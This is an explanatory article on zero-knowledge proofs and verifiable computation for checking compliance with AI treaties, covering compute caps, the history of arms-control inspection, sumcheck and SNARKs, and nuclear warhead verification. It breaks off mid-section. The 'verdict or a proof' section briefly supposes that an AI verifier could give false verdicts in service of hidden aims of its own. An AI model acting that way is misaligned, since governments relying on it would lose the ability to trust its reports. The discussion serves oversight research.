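# Zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable computation for checking compliance with AI agreements

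## What an AI agreement would need checked, and why secrecy gets in the way

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Nuclear arms control has used satellites, seismographs and visiting inspectors for this. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would need verification too, but most of what an inspector would want to see is software and data that the owner guards closely. Cryptography offers a possible solution in the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Zero-knowledge proofs are part of verifiable computation, a wider family of methods for checking a calculation that someone else carried out.

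The prover makes a claim and must convince the inspector that it is true. Here the prover is usually the state or company that runs the AI chips, and the inspector might be another state, an international agency or an auditor.

Proposals for such agreements are well ahead of the diplomacy. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that will work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, addresses how to turn a governance goal into a claim that somebody can check, a step that such statements leave out.

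### Models, computation and fingerprints

An AI model is, for most purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, has 671 billion weights. Training sets the weights, for instance by repeatedly adjusting them until the model predicts the next word in a huge body of text. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so developers count them among their most valuable secrets.

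Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights in use by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That agrees with the figure of 3 × 10²⁴ in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. A much smaller training run of 10²² FLOP would take sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, according to the same draft.

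Cryptography can pin down data on this scale without anyone handing the data over. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any size, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string: change one weight out of 671 billion and the model's hash comes out completely different. A commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. A company could hash its weights together with a long random number and publish the result on Monday, and on Friday it could not pass off different weights as Monday's. (The random number stops outsiders from hashing a likely guess and comparing.)

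A Merkle root does the same for a large collection. The owner hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To show later that one document belongs to a committed set of about a million, the owner reveals that document and twenty hashes (640 bytes of hashes in total) and keeps the other documents private. The commitment stops the owner from changing the data later, but it doesn't show that the data are what the owner says they are, so an owner could still commit to falsified training records.

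### Four rules and the claims behind them

The proposed rules look quite different, but they have a good deal in common when written as claims for a prover to establish.

| Rule | Claim the prover must establish | What the prover would want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The run that produced these weights used fewer than a fixed number of operations, and no larger run took place | Training code, data, model design |
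| Declaration of large runs | Every run above the threshold is on the list | What each group of chips is doing, including military work |
| Serving only evaluated models | The model that answers users has the same weights as the model that passed the tests | The weights, users' questions |
| Banned training data | No item in the training set falls in a forbidden class, such as certain biological sequences | The training set |

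Proposals disagree on where to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure above which training would be illegal. The figures span a thousandfold range, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the lowest, from Scher's draft treaty, would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty counts operations because they are relatively easy to define and measure. But they are only a proxy for what a model can do, and an "imperfect" one according to *Summary* (2026), a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI also says the rule about evaluated models is needed because a developer could otherwise submit a weaker model for testing and deploy a stronger one.

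*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. It assumes that companies and states must declare the chips they own and what they use them for. An inspector must then check that each declaration is true and that the declared use is allowed. The inspector must also check that there are no undeclared uses, either on known chips or in unreported data centres. If both checks succeed, all large-scale computing complies with the agreement.

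A cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught, so a scheme with a 99 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre has roughly a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Baker and colleagues add that several violations, each too small to notice, could together amount to a large one, so the thresholds need some slack. A prover can attach a cryptographic proof to a computation it has declared, but proofs about declared runs cannot establish that every run was declared.

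### Why looking is dangerous

Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that states can nearly always admit inspectors but seldom do. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot explain why arms control is rare, because a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory.

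Their model has two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, τ the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of trying. Let G be what the arming state gains from success, compared with what it would get as punishment, and S the total value that a deal saves the two sides. A discount factor δ, below 1, makes next period's payoffs count for slightly less than today's. The arming state can be relied on to comply only if

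δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that the arming state can expect to forfeit by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The inequality therefore sets a minimum for τ, which rises when arming is quick or the prize is large. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the more the monitoring state sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and past some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

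It follows from the model that a deal would always be possible if openness gave away nothing of military use, however great the temptation to cheat. This is a strong theoretical case for zero-knowledge methods, which are designed to raise τ and reveal nothing else. One caveat is that the model excludes false alarms, which real monitoring produces.

Coe and Vaynman chose their own historical cases, so the evidence is suggestive, but Iraq is hard to dismiss. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. Other countries were never assured that the programmes had stopped, and Coe and Vaynman count that among the causes of the 2003 war.

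The trade-off is more severe when an inspection could expose other secrets, and inspecting AI could expose many. Baker and colleagues think states could accept disclosing where their data centres are, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. Declarations of what the chips are doing would be harder to accept, because they would contain the weights and algorithms themselves. An inspector can't take a missile away, but one who copied the weights would have the model itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the trade-off "the central political challenge" for some of the agreements they study.

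### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks show how such a dispute goes in practice. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. Kennedy (1963) wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that it had first asked for twelve to twenty visits a year, then for eight to ten. By February 1963 it was asking for seven, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, and the Soviet side was talking of two or three. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought any more than three would amount to spying.

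Both sides tried to get around this. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev proposed "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that would record without foreign staff, and suggested three locations. Kennedy replied that all three lay outside the most earthquake-prone areas, so the stations might detect more events but would do little to show which ones were earthquakes. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, so it did not need on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

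In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) concludes that no technical expert had derived either number, three or seven, and that each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, then considers a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. He argues that in AI the familiar problems of verification interact, so that "an improvement in one can worsen another".

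Better analysis of monitoring data makes it easier to catch a forbidden run, but also to infer things the data were never meant to show. Even a series of reports that state only whether a laboratory complied might reveal how often it runs experiments. The inspected state fears this and hands over less data, which leaves the inspector with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and renews the fear of spying. Daley offers this as an argument and has no measurements of how strong the loop would be. Zero-knowledge methods would weaken the loop at one point by limiting what each message can reveal, but they would not hide that a prover sent a message, or when.

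Scholars disagree about what stops agreements. Coe and Vaynman hold that domestic opponents get their way only because the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is usually severe. If so, a method that leaks nothing should weaken much of their case. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, in which political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable. Opponents of a full test ban, for example, stressed that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practical importance depended on assumptions that each camp picked to suit itself. If Gallagher is right, even a flawless proof would only move the argument to some other doubt. Daley holds that a zero-knowledge protocol cannot determine how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept,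 which seems correct on either view.

### A verdict or a proof

One way to protect secrets during an inspection is to have a machine examine them, since a human inspector would remember what they read. Baker and colleagues describe computing clusters whose security both sides have confirmed, so that a great deal of information can enter but only a little can leave, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Fixed tests could run inside, or AI agents could investigate more freely and follow up anything that looked odd. An AI system that itself judges whether the prover is keeping the agreement is called a machine verifier.

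But a sealed room protects the secrets without making the verdict more accurate. Both governments would have to believe that the system reasons well, that nobody has trained it to favour one side, and that it has no aims of its own that a false verdict might serve. At present nobody can verify the last of these for an advanced AI system. MIRI observes that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that the written specifications of behaviour on which developers train their models are "far from reliable". Secrecy makes matters worse, because an inspector who doubts the verdict cannot go back to the evidence. The trust problem is that two governments that do not trust each other would be staking their security on a system that neither can vouch for. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May 2026 meeting of researchers in the field, still lists as an open question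 how to use AI for confidential analysis without compromising security or accuracy.

A proof can be checked without trusting the person or system that produced it. Suppose somebody claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and writes down 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm the claim by doing the multiplication, whether the factors came from a friend, a rival or a machine with unknown aims. In the same way, an inspector would run a checker, a small public program that accepts or rejects a proof, without having to judge whoever produced it. The inspector would still rely on the checker, the mathematics behind it and the exact wording of the claim, but this requires much less trust than relying on the judgment of an AI system.

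The multiplication convinces by putting both factors on the table, however, and no government is going to do that with its weights.

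## How a proof can convince without revealing

Most proofs reveal more than the truth of the claim. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 to prove that 8051 is not prime also reveals its factors. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) showed in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that a prover can prove some claims without revealing any such extra information.

The first zero-knowledge proofs loosened the ordinary idea of a proof. The inspector asks randomly chosen questions instead of reading a finished document, and accepts a tiny chance of being convinced of something false. As Thaler (2023) explains in the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, the randomness is essential because a prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, making the interaction unnecessary.

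### The three properties

An interactive proof consists of instructions for the prover and instructions for the inspector. Both start from the same claim, and the inspector's work has to stay manageable, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. Two conditions must then hold:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and both parties follow their instructions, the inspector accepts, except with very small probability.
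- Soundness: if the claim is false, the inspector accepts only with very small probability, whatever the prover does.

In the original definition, the probability of error is "very small" if, for every fixed k, it is below 1/ℓᵏ once the claim's length ℓ is large enough. The probability of error in a single round hardly matters, because repeating the round reduces the overall probability. A dishonest prover with a 1/2 chance of passing one round has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent rounds.

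Soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest and the inspector doesn't know what program the prover is running. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the inspector has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses.

Zero knowledge is harder to define, because the definition must rule out partial leaks, such as the inspector learning half of the secret. The definition starts from the inspector's view, which consists of its own random choices and every message it receives during the conversation. A protocol has zero knowledge if, for every efficient strategy an inspector might follow, including dishonest ones, there is an efficient program, called the simulator, that produces convincing imitations of the view without any help from the prover. The simulator gets the claim and whatever the inspector knew beforehand, but not the secret.

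If an inspector could extract part of a model's weights from a real conversation with the prover, it could also run the simulator and extract the same weights from the imitation, without ever interacting with the prover. The real conversation therefore cannot be what revealed the weights.

Zero knowledge comes in three strengths, depending on how closely imitations match real views. It is perfect if the two follow exactly the same probabilities. It is statistical if they differ so slightly that a judge with unlimited computing time, but only a reasonable number of samples, could do essentially no better than guess which was which. It is computational if a judge with limited computing time could do essentially no better than guess.

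Some protocols fail because the inspector's random choices count as part of the view. Suppose a prover wants to show that it can factor 8,051, the number from the previous section, and offers to find square roots as evidence. (When a number is hundreds of digits long, finding such roots is as hard as factoring it.) The inspector secretly picks 90, squares it to get 8,100, and sends the remainder after division by 8,051, which is 49. Four numbers below 8,051 have a square that leaves this remainder: 7, 90, 7,961 and 8,044. The prover picks one of them at random and replies with 7.

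The inspector can find the two factors by combining the 7 with the 90 they remember, since 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. The messages alone, 49 and 7, would not help, because anyone could produce them by squaring 7. An inspector who runs this protocol learns the factors about half the time. Goldwasser and colleagues use a protocol of this kind to explain why the simulator must imitate the random choices as well as the messages.

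Philippe, Barak and Glaser point out in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that soundness protects the inspector only if the inspector follows the protocol, and zero knowledge protects the prover only if the prover does. A careless prover can therefore leak its secrets even through a protocol that is zero-knowledge in theory.

### A proof with locked boxes

The best-known example, from Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, needs only boxes and keys. It concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. A graph is three-colourable if each dot can be given one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Checking a colouring is easy, but finding one for a large graph can be extremely hard. The prover has a colouring and wants to convince the inspector that it exists without showing it.

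Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red dots might become blue and all the blue ones green. It writes each dot's new colour on a slip of paper, locks each slip in its own box, and gives the inspector the boxes without the keys.
2. The inspector picks one line of the graph at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
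4. The inspector opens them and rejects the claim unless they contain two different colours from the permitted three.

The prover then takes the boxes back, shuffles the colours afresh, and the next round begins.

An honest prover always passes. If the graph has no valid colouring, then whatever the prover locks away, at least one line must have the same colour at both ends or a colour that isn't allowed. If the graph has m lines, the inspector has at least a 1/m chance of finding such a line in each round.

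The smallest graph that cannot be three-coloured has four dots and six lines, with each dot joined to the other three. Two of the dots must share a colour, so at best a cheat's colouring has one line whose ends match. The cheat then survives one round with probability 5/6 and n rounds with probability (5/6)ⁿ. That is 16 per cent after 10 rounds, 0.14 per cent after 36, and about one in 83 million after 100. For a graph with m lines, Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, which is 36 here and keeps the cheat's chance below e⁻ᵐ.

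The inspector learns nothing about the colouring, because in each round it sees two different colours, and all six ordered pairs are equally likely whatever the colouring is. If the prover did not reshuffle the colours before every round, the inspector could piece together the whole colouring, one line at a time.

The simulator shows this rigorously. It picks a line in advance, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and puts arbitrary contents in the other boxes. If the inspector asks for that line, the simulator keeps the round; otherwise it erases the round and tries again, which takes about six attempts per round on the four-dot graph. The result looks just like a recording of a real session, even though the simulator never had a colouring and no valid colouring of the four-dot graph exists.

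The protocol can convince an inspector even though recordings of it are easy to fake, because a real prover, unlike a forger, cannot erase a round after hearing the question. The evidence therefore works only for the inspector who was there and chose the questions. A third government shown the recording would have no reason to believe it.

Running all the rounds at once to save time may also break the argument. A simulator would then have to guess all 36 lines correctly together, and erasing one bad guess could change the inspector's other questions. Goldreich and colleagues discuss this problem for a similar protocol, which probably isn't zero-knowledge when its rounds are run all at once.

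Over a network, the prover uses cryptographic commitments instead of boxes. It encrypts each colour together with a fresh random string, and later opens the commitment by revealing both. Each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, so the prover can't change a colour afterwards, however much computing power it has. An inspector with unlimited computing power could decrypt all the colours, so the zero knowledge is only computational.

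The result extends far beyond graph colouring. Computer scientists already knew how to translate any claim with short, quickly checkable evidence into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the claim is true. Every such claim therefore has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. This includes claims of interest to an arms inspector, such as that the committed weights give a particular answer to a particular question.

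The translation would be impractical. A graph for a large computation would have billions of lines, and the proof would need the square of that number of rounds, which is more than a million million million. The 1991 result showed that zero-knowledge proofs exist for nearly everything an inspector might ask about, but it left open how to make them efficient enough to use.

### Checking a calculation without redoing it

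The solution came largely from research on verifiable computation, which was not concerned with secrecy. Someone who rents a cloud company's computers wants to know that a result is correct without repeating the computation. The obstacle is the amount of work checking takes, and the customer may be free to see everything.

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two N-by-N matrices in the ordinary way takes N³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with about 3N². For N = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

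The check uses arithmetic modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, the only numbers are 0 to 100, and 60 + 60 = 19. Such a system is called a field because it allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero), much as with ordinary fractions.

Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of A and B. In Thaler's version of the check, the inspector picks a random number r, forms the column of numbers x = (1, r, r², …), and tests whether

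C·x = A·(B·x)

The brackets in A·(B·x) save work because the inspector only ever multiplies a table by a single column. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover's C has 51 in place of 50, and the inspector picks r = 10, so that x = (1, 10). Modulo 101, A·(B·x) is (37, 38) but C·x is (37, 48), so the inspector rejects the claim.

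The check rarely misses an error, for a reason that almost everything in the rest of this section relies on. The difference between a wrong row and the right one is a polynomial in r, an expression built from powers of r, with highest power at most N − 1. A nonzero polynomial of that degree equals zero for at most N − 1 values of r. An inspector who picks r at random therefore misses the error with probability at most (N − 1)/p. In the example, the error would have gone unnoticed only at r = 0, a chance of 1 in 101. With N = 10,000 and a prime near 2¹²⁸, typical in practice, the chance is about 3 in 10³⁵.

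Freivalds' check still requires the inspector to hold all three tables. The sumcheck protocol goes further by letting a prover convince an inspector of the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of 0 and 1 as inputs, without the inspector adding them up. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it around 1990, and Thaler calls it the most important tool for designing efficient interactive proofs.

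Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ over the field of 101 elements. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the sum is 4. The prover claims this, and the conversation runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up over x₂ only and leaves x₁ as an unknown X. Since f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = X + 3X, it sends 4X.
2. The inspector puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claim. It then picks a random challenge, 5. Putting 5 into 4X gives 20, so the prover must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 20.
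3. The prover sends f(5, X), which is 5 + 10X.
4. The inspector puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as required. It picks another challenge, 3, and 5 + 10X becomes 35.
5. The inspector works out f(5, 3) = 5 + 2·5·3 = 35 for itself and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 5. Sending the true line, 4X, would fail the inspector's test at once, so the prover sends another line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 5X. The challenge 5 turns this into a claim of 25, when the true value is 20. The prover can pass the next check by sending 5 + 15X, since its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 20, which add up to 25. But the challenge 3 then gives 50, while the inspector calculates 35 and so detects the false claim. The lecture notes in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) include a similar case, in which a cheating prover passes every intermediate check and fails only the last one.

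The cheat can succeed only if a random challenge happens to turn the false claim into a true one. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges in each round would do this. Over two rounds, the cheat succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent. In general the bound is vd/|F|, where v is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one variable, and |F| is the number of elements in the field. With a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound in this example would be about 6 in 10³⁹.

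This method saves no work when there are only two variables. But with 30 variables the sum has over a billion terms, and the inspector still needs only 30 short messages and one evaluation of f at the end. An honest prover does not do much more work than adding up the terms. Many calculations are sums of this kind, including every entry in a product of two matrices.

However, sumcheck reveals information about f. Four coefficients define any polynomial of the same shape as f, and the prover's two messages give the inspector three independent equations for them. If those coefficients were model weights, the prover would have revealed most of the information about them. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner, 2017) presents versions with perfect zero knowledge. To hide f, the prover usually commits to a random polynomial first and then runs sumcheck on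 a mixture of that polynomial and f, so that each message by itself looks random.

### From a program to a short proof

An inspector wants to check programs, and most programs must first be translated into polynomials. A program is a long series of simple instructions, each of which changes a few registers (the processor's own small storage cells) or one place in memory. To begin the translation, the prover runs the program and records the contents of the registers after every step. This record is called the trace.

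Each instruction then becomes an equation between neighbouring lines of the trace. If a step multiplies register 1 by register 2 and puts the result in register 3, the equation is r₃ − r₁r₂ = 0, with r₃ taken from the line after the step. The equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces a value b to be 0 or 1. The equations can only add and multiply, so the prover does any division itself and writes down the answer. For 1/b it supplies a number e, and the equation e·b − 1 = 0 checks it. Further equations ensure that each value the program reads from memory is the one it last wrote there.

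Recording only the changes greatly reduces the number of operations to check. Thaler describes a simpler translation that copies the entire memory at every step. For a program with a billion steps and a million memory cells, it would produce on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Working from the trace brings this down to not much more than the number of steps.

The inspector now has perhaps a billion equations, all of which should come to zero. It multiplies each by a random weight and asks for the total. If even one equation is wrong, the total is almost certainly not zero, for the same reason that Freivalds' check works. The total is a sum over the steps of the program, and a billion steps can be numbered with 30 binary digits. Each digit becomes a variable, so the inspector can use sumcheck to verify the total with only 30 variables.

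At the end of sumcheck, the inspector needs the value of a polynomial derived from the trace at a random point. For any table with one entry for each combination of 0s and 1s, exactly one polynomial matches the table and has no variable raised to a power above one. In the earlier example, f is the polynomial for the table 0, 0, 1, 3. If two tables differ in a single entry, their polynomials differ at almost every point when the field is large. A prover who forges one step out of a billion therefore changes the polynomial at nearly every point the inspector might pick.

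So far the prover and the inspector still have to exchange messages once for every variable. Letting the prover choose the random challenges itself, or publishing a list of them beforehand, would avoid this but make cheating easy. Suppose the prover in the earlier example wants to claim a sum of 5 and knows that the first challenge will be 5. It sends 23 + 60X. At 0 and 1 this gives 23 + 83 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101, so it passes the inspector's test. At 5 it gives 323, which is 20 modulo 101, the same as the true value. The prover can then answer the remaining rounds honestly, and the inspector will accept the false sum.

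Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir's 1986 solution computes each challenge by hashing the claim together with all the messages the prover has sent so far. If the prover alters a message to suit a challenge, the hash changes and so does the challenge. Leaving the claim out of the hash has opened real systems to forgery. The method works only when the inspector's messages are all random numbers, as they are in sumcheck. The prover can then produce the whole conversation alone and send it as a single file. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the file, so an inspector could pass it on to another government as proof, which was not possible with the recording of the locked boxes.

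Hashing lets a cheating prover try one false message after another in private until a lucky challenge turns up. A laptop could do this in an instant over a field of 101 elements. In a live conversation, each attempt takes time and the inspector notices the failures. Thaler compares the two cases for a protocol with a cheating chance of 2⁻⁶⁰ per attempt. A billion live attempts, at one a second, would take more than thirty years and would still almost certainly fail, but modern computers can readily compute 2⁶⁰ hashes. Designers of non-interactive proofs therefore aim to make cheating take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps of work.

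The trace is enormous, and the inspector shouldn't have to read it. The prover therefore commits to the trace's polynomial before it can know any of the challenges. It can later reveal the polynomial's value at one point, with short evidence that the value belongs to the committed polynomial. Some commitment schemes use Merkle roots, and others use elliptic curves.

The result is a SNARK, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". It is short because the commitment is short, because the inspector needs values at only a few points, and because sumcheck adds only one message each time the computation doubles in length. For a table of 2³⁰ entries of 16 bytes each, about 17 gigabytes, sumcheck takes 30 messages. If each message holds four 16-byte numbers, the messages total 1,920 bytes. The proof also includes evidence for the opened values, and the size of that evidence depends on the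 commitment scheme. The checker's work shrinks in a similar way, but the prover's does not. The prover has to run the program and then do much additional arithmetic to prove it, which takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

"Of knowledge" means that the prover must have the evidence. There are so many possible weight files that at least one almost certainly has any given hash and also produces any given output. A proof that suitable weights exist would therefore be nearly worthless to the inspector, who wants to know that the prover has them.

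Writing equations for every new program is slow and error-prone. The designers of a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) instead write them once, for the instruction set of a simple general-purpose processor. Anyone can then prove a run of any program compiled for that processor. The inspector identifies the program by its hash and checks that it produced the given output from the given inputs. Proving a run this way is much slower than using equations written for one task, such as multiplying matrices, because every step carries the overhead of simulating a processor.

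### Proofs, arguments and encryption

The A in SNARK stands for "argument", which in cryptography is sound only against provers with limited computing power, whereas a proof is sound against any prover. Sumcheck is a proof when the inspector can evaluate f for itself. A SNARK is an argument because convincing SNARKs for false claims exist, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them. It could look for two traces with the same commitment, or try messages until the hashes gave the values it needed.

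Present-day proof systems for AI are sound only against provers with limited computing power. For example, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for auditing language models, defines soundness against efficient provers only. Under an AI agreement, the prover may be a state with vast data centres, so it matters how much computing power a false proof would take. By Thaler's figures, all the world's Bitcoin miners computed about 2⁸⁰ hashes every 18 hours in 2022. At that rate, an attack requiring 2¹²⁸ hashes would take more than 500 billion years. Brute force is not a realistic worry at that level, though somebody might still discover a more efficient attack.

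For claims in general, soundness and secrecy probably cannot both hold against unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues cite results showing that if the hardest claims with checkable evidence, three-colouring among them, had proofs with perfect or even statistical zero knowledge, a large part of complexity theory's accepted picture would be wrong. Either the prover or the inspector therefore has to rely on the other's computing power being limited. For an AI agreement, there is a good case for having the inspector do so, because a forger has to succeed before handing over the proof, whereas an inspector can keep the file and attack it with the computers of thirty years from now. A state that expects its secrets to matter for that long should prefer an argument with statistical zero knowledge to a proof with computational zero knowledge.

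Zero-knowledge proofs also differ from encryption, though the two are easy to confuse. Encryption hides data but, like a commitment, doesn't show that the data are what their owner claims. Fully homomorphic encryption even lets a company compute on a customer's data without being able to read them. But it doesn't show the customer that the company ran the right computation, which is the problem MIT's notes start from.

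A proof can be verifiable without being private. A SNARK is short, but the few values it reveals come straight from the trace, and two kilobytes is enough to hold a password. Only a zkSNARK, which adds random masking, also has zero knowledge. Product names don't reliably show whether a system has this property. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two industries, warn that people in the cryptocurrency business often write "ZK" when they mean only that a proof is short, and the "zk" in "zkVM" can be equally loose. A government would need to ask whether a particular system has the masking switched on.

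A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the claim it proves. If a company proves in zero knowledge that its model scored 71 on a test of dangerous skills, the inspector learns the score. A company that wants to keep the exact score private has to prove something weaker, for instance that the score was below 80.

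## Zero-knowledge proofs about physical objects: nuclear warheads

Arms controllers have struggled for decades to verify nuclear warheads without exposing secrets. Treaties between the United States and Russia have relied on checking missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to count. A treaty that limited the warheads themselves, including those in storage, would need a way to tell real warheads from dummies, or a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep its weapons. But any measurement good enough to identify a warhead would also reveal details of its design.

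*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) divides possible fake warheads into two kinds. An isotopic hoax has the right shape but cheaper material, such as reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade. Isotopes are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons, and only some are good for bombs. A geometric hoax has the right material in a useless shape, such as rough slabs in place of a precisely made hollow sphere.

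### A sealed device with two lights

The older solution is an information barrier, an electronic device that takes the secret measurement, analyses it and shows only a green light for "pass" or a red one for "fail". The device can test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, as in the Trilateral Initiative, which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002. It can also compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. Attribute tests are easier to fool than template comparisons, because a prover who knows the thresholds knows which fakes will pass.

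Both sides have to trust the measuring device. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, defines certification as satisfying the prover that the device leaks nothing, and authentication as satisfying the inspector that its lights reflect a real measurement. These goals conflict. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe and colleagues report that project teams usually expect the prover to supply the device. That makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely hard, because the prover could have hidden a switch that turns the light green. The inspector can't take the device apart afterwards because it has handled secret data.

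Philippe and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the inspector builds the device and the prover runs it inside a box that blocks radio signals. The prover commits to the result and keeps the device permanently, so it can test the device to destruction before releasing the result. One leak remains possible, because the inspector could have built the device to test for something else. A red light might then mean, for instance, that the radius of a plutonium sphere exceeds a certain value.

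An information barrier is the closest thing in arms control to an AI verifier, since inspectors cannot trace the verdict of either one back to the evidence. The barrier should be much easier to trust, because its designers can specify in advance what it has to calculate and test it on samples of known mass, whereas an AI verifier would have to exercise judgment. Yet Philippe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that, after some two decades of work, nobody had proved that both sides could trust even the barrier, which is a discouraging precedent for using an AI verifier.

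### Topping up the bubbles

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a measurement that the inspector could see in full. In their 2012 paper, they illustrate the idea with a prover who wants to show that two small bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. The prover prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. The prover then empties one bag into one bucket of the tenth pair and the second bag into the other, and the inspector checks that the totals match. If the prover had doctored one pair to hide a difference between the bags, there would be only a one-in-ten chance that the inspector left that pair for last.

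The warhead version uses neutrons in place of marbles. A beam of neutrons passing through an object produces a radiograph, much like an X-ray image, because some parts block more neutrons than others. The first design disguised the radiograph by starting each detector at a secret random number and letting the count wrap around, so that 5 + 4 became 1 in a counter with eight settings. That detector was hypothetical, and by 2013 the three had settled on bubble detectors, which already existed.

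A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets, each hot enough to boil but unable to start boiling by itself. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble that stays in place. The tube has no electronics to tamper with. Bubbles accumulate, so the prover can add some before the measurement.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, built the protocol on this property. With the details from their 2013 paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, it runs as follows:

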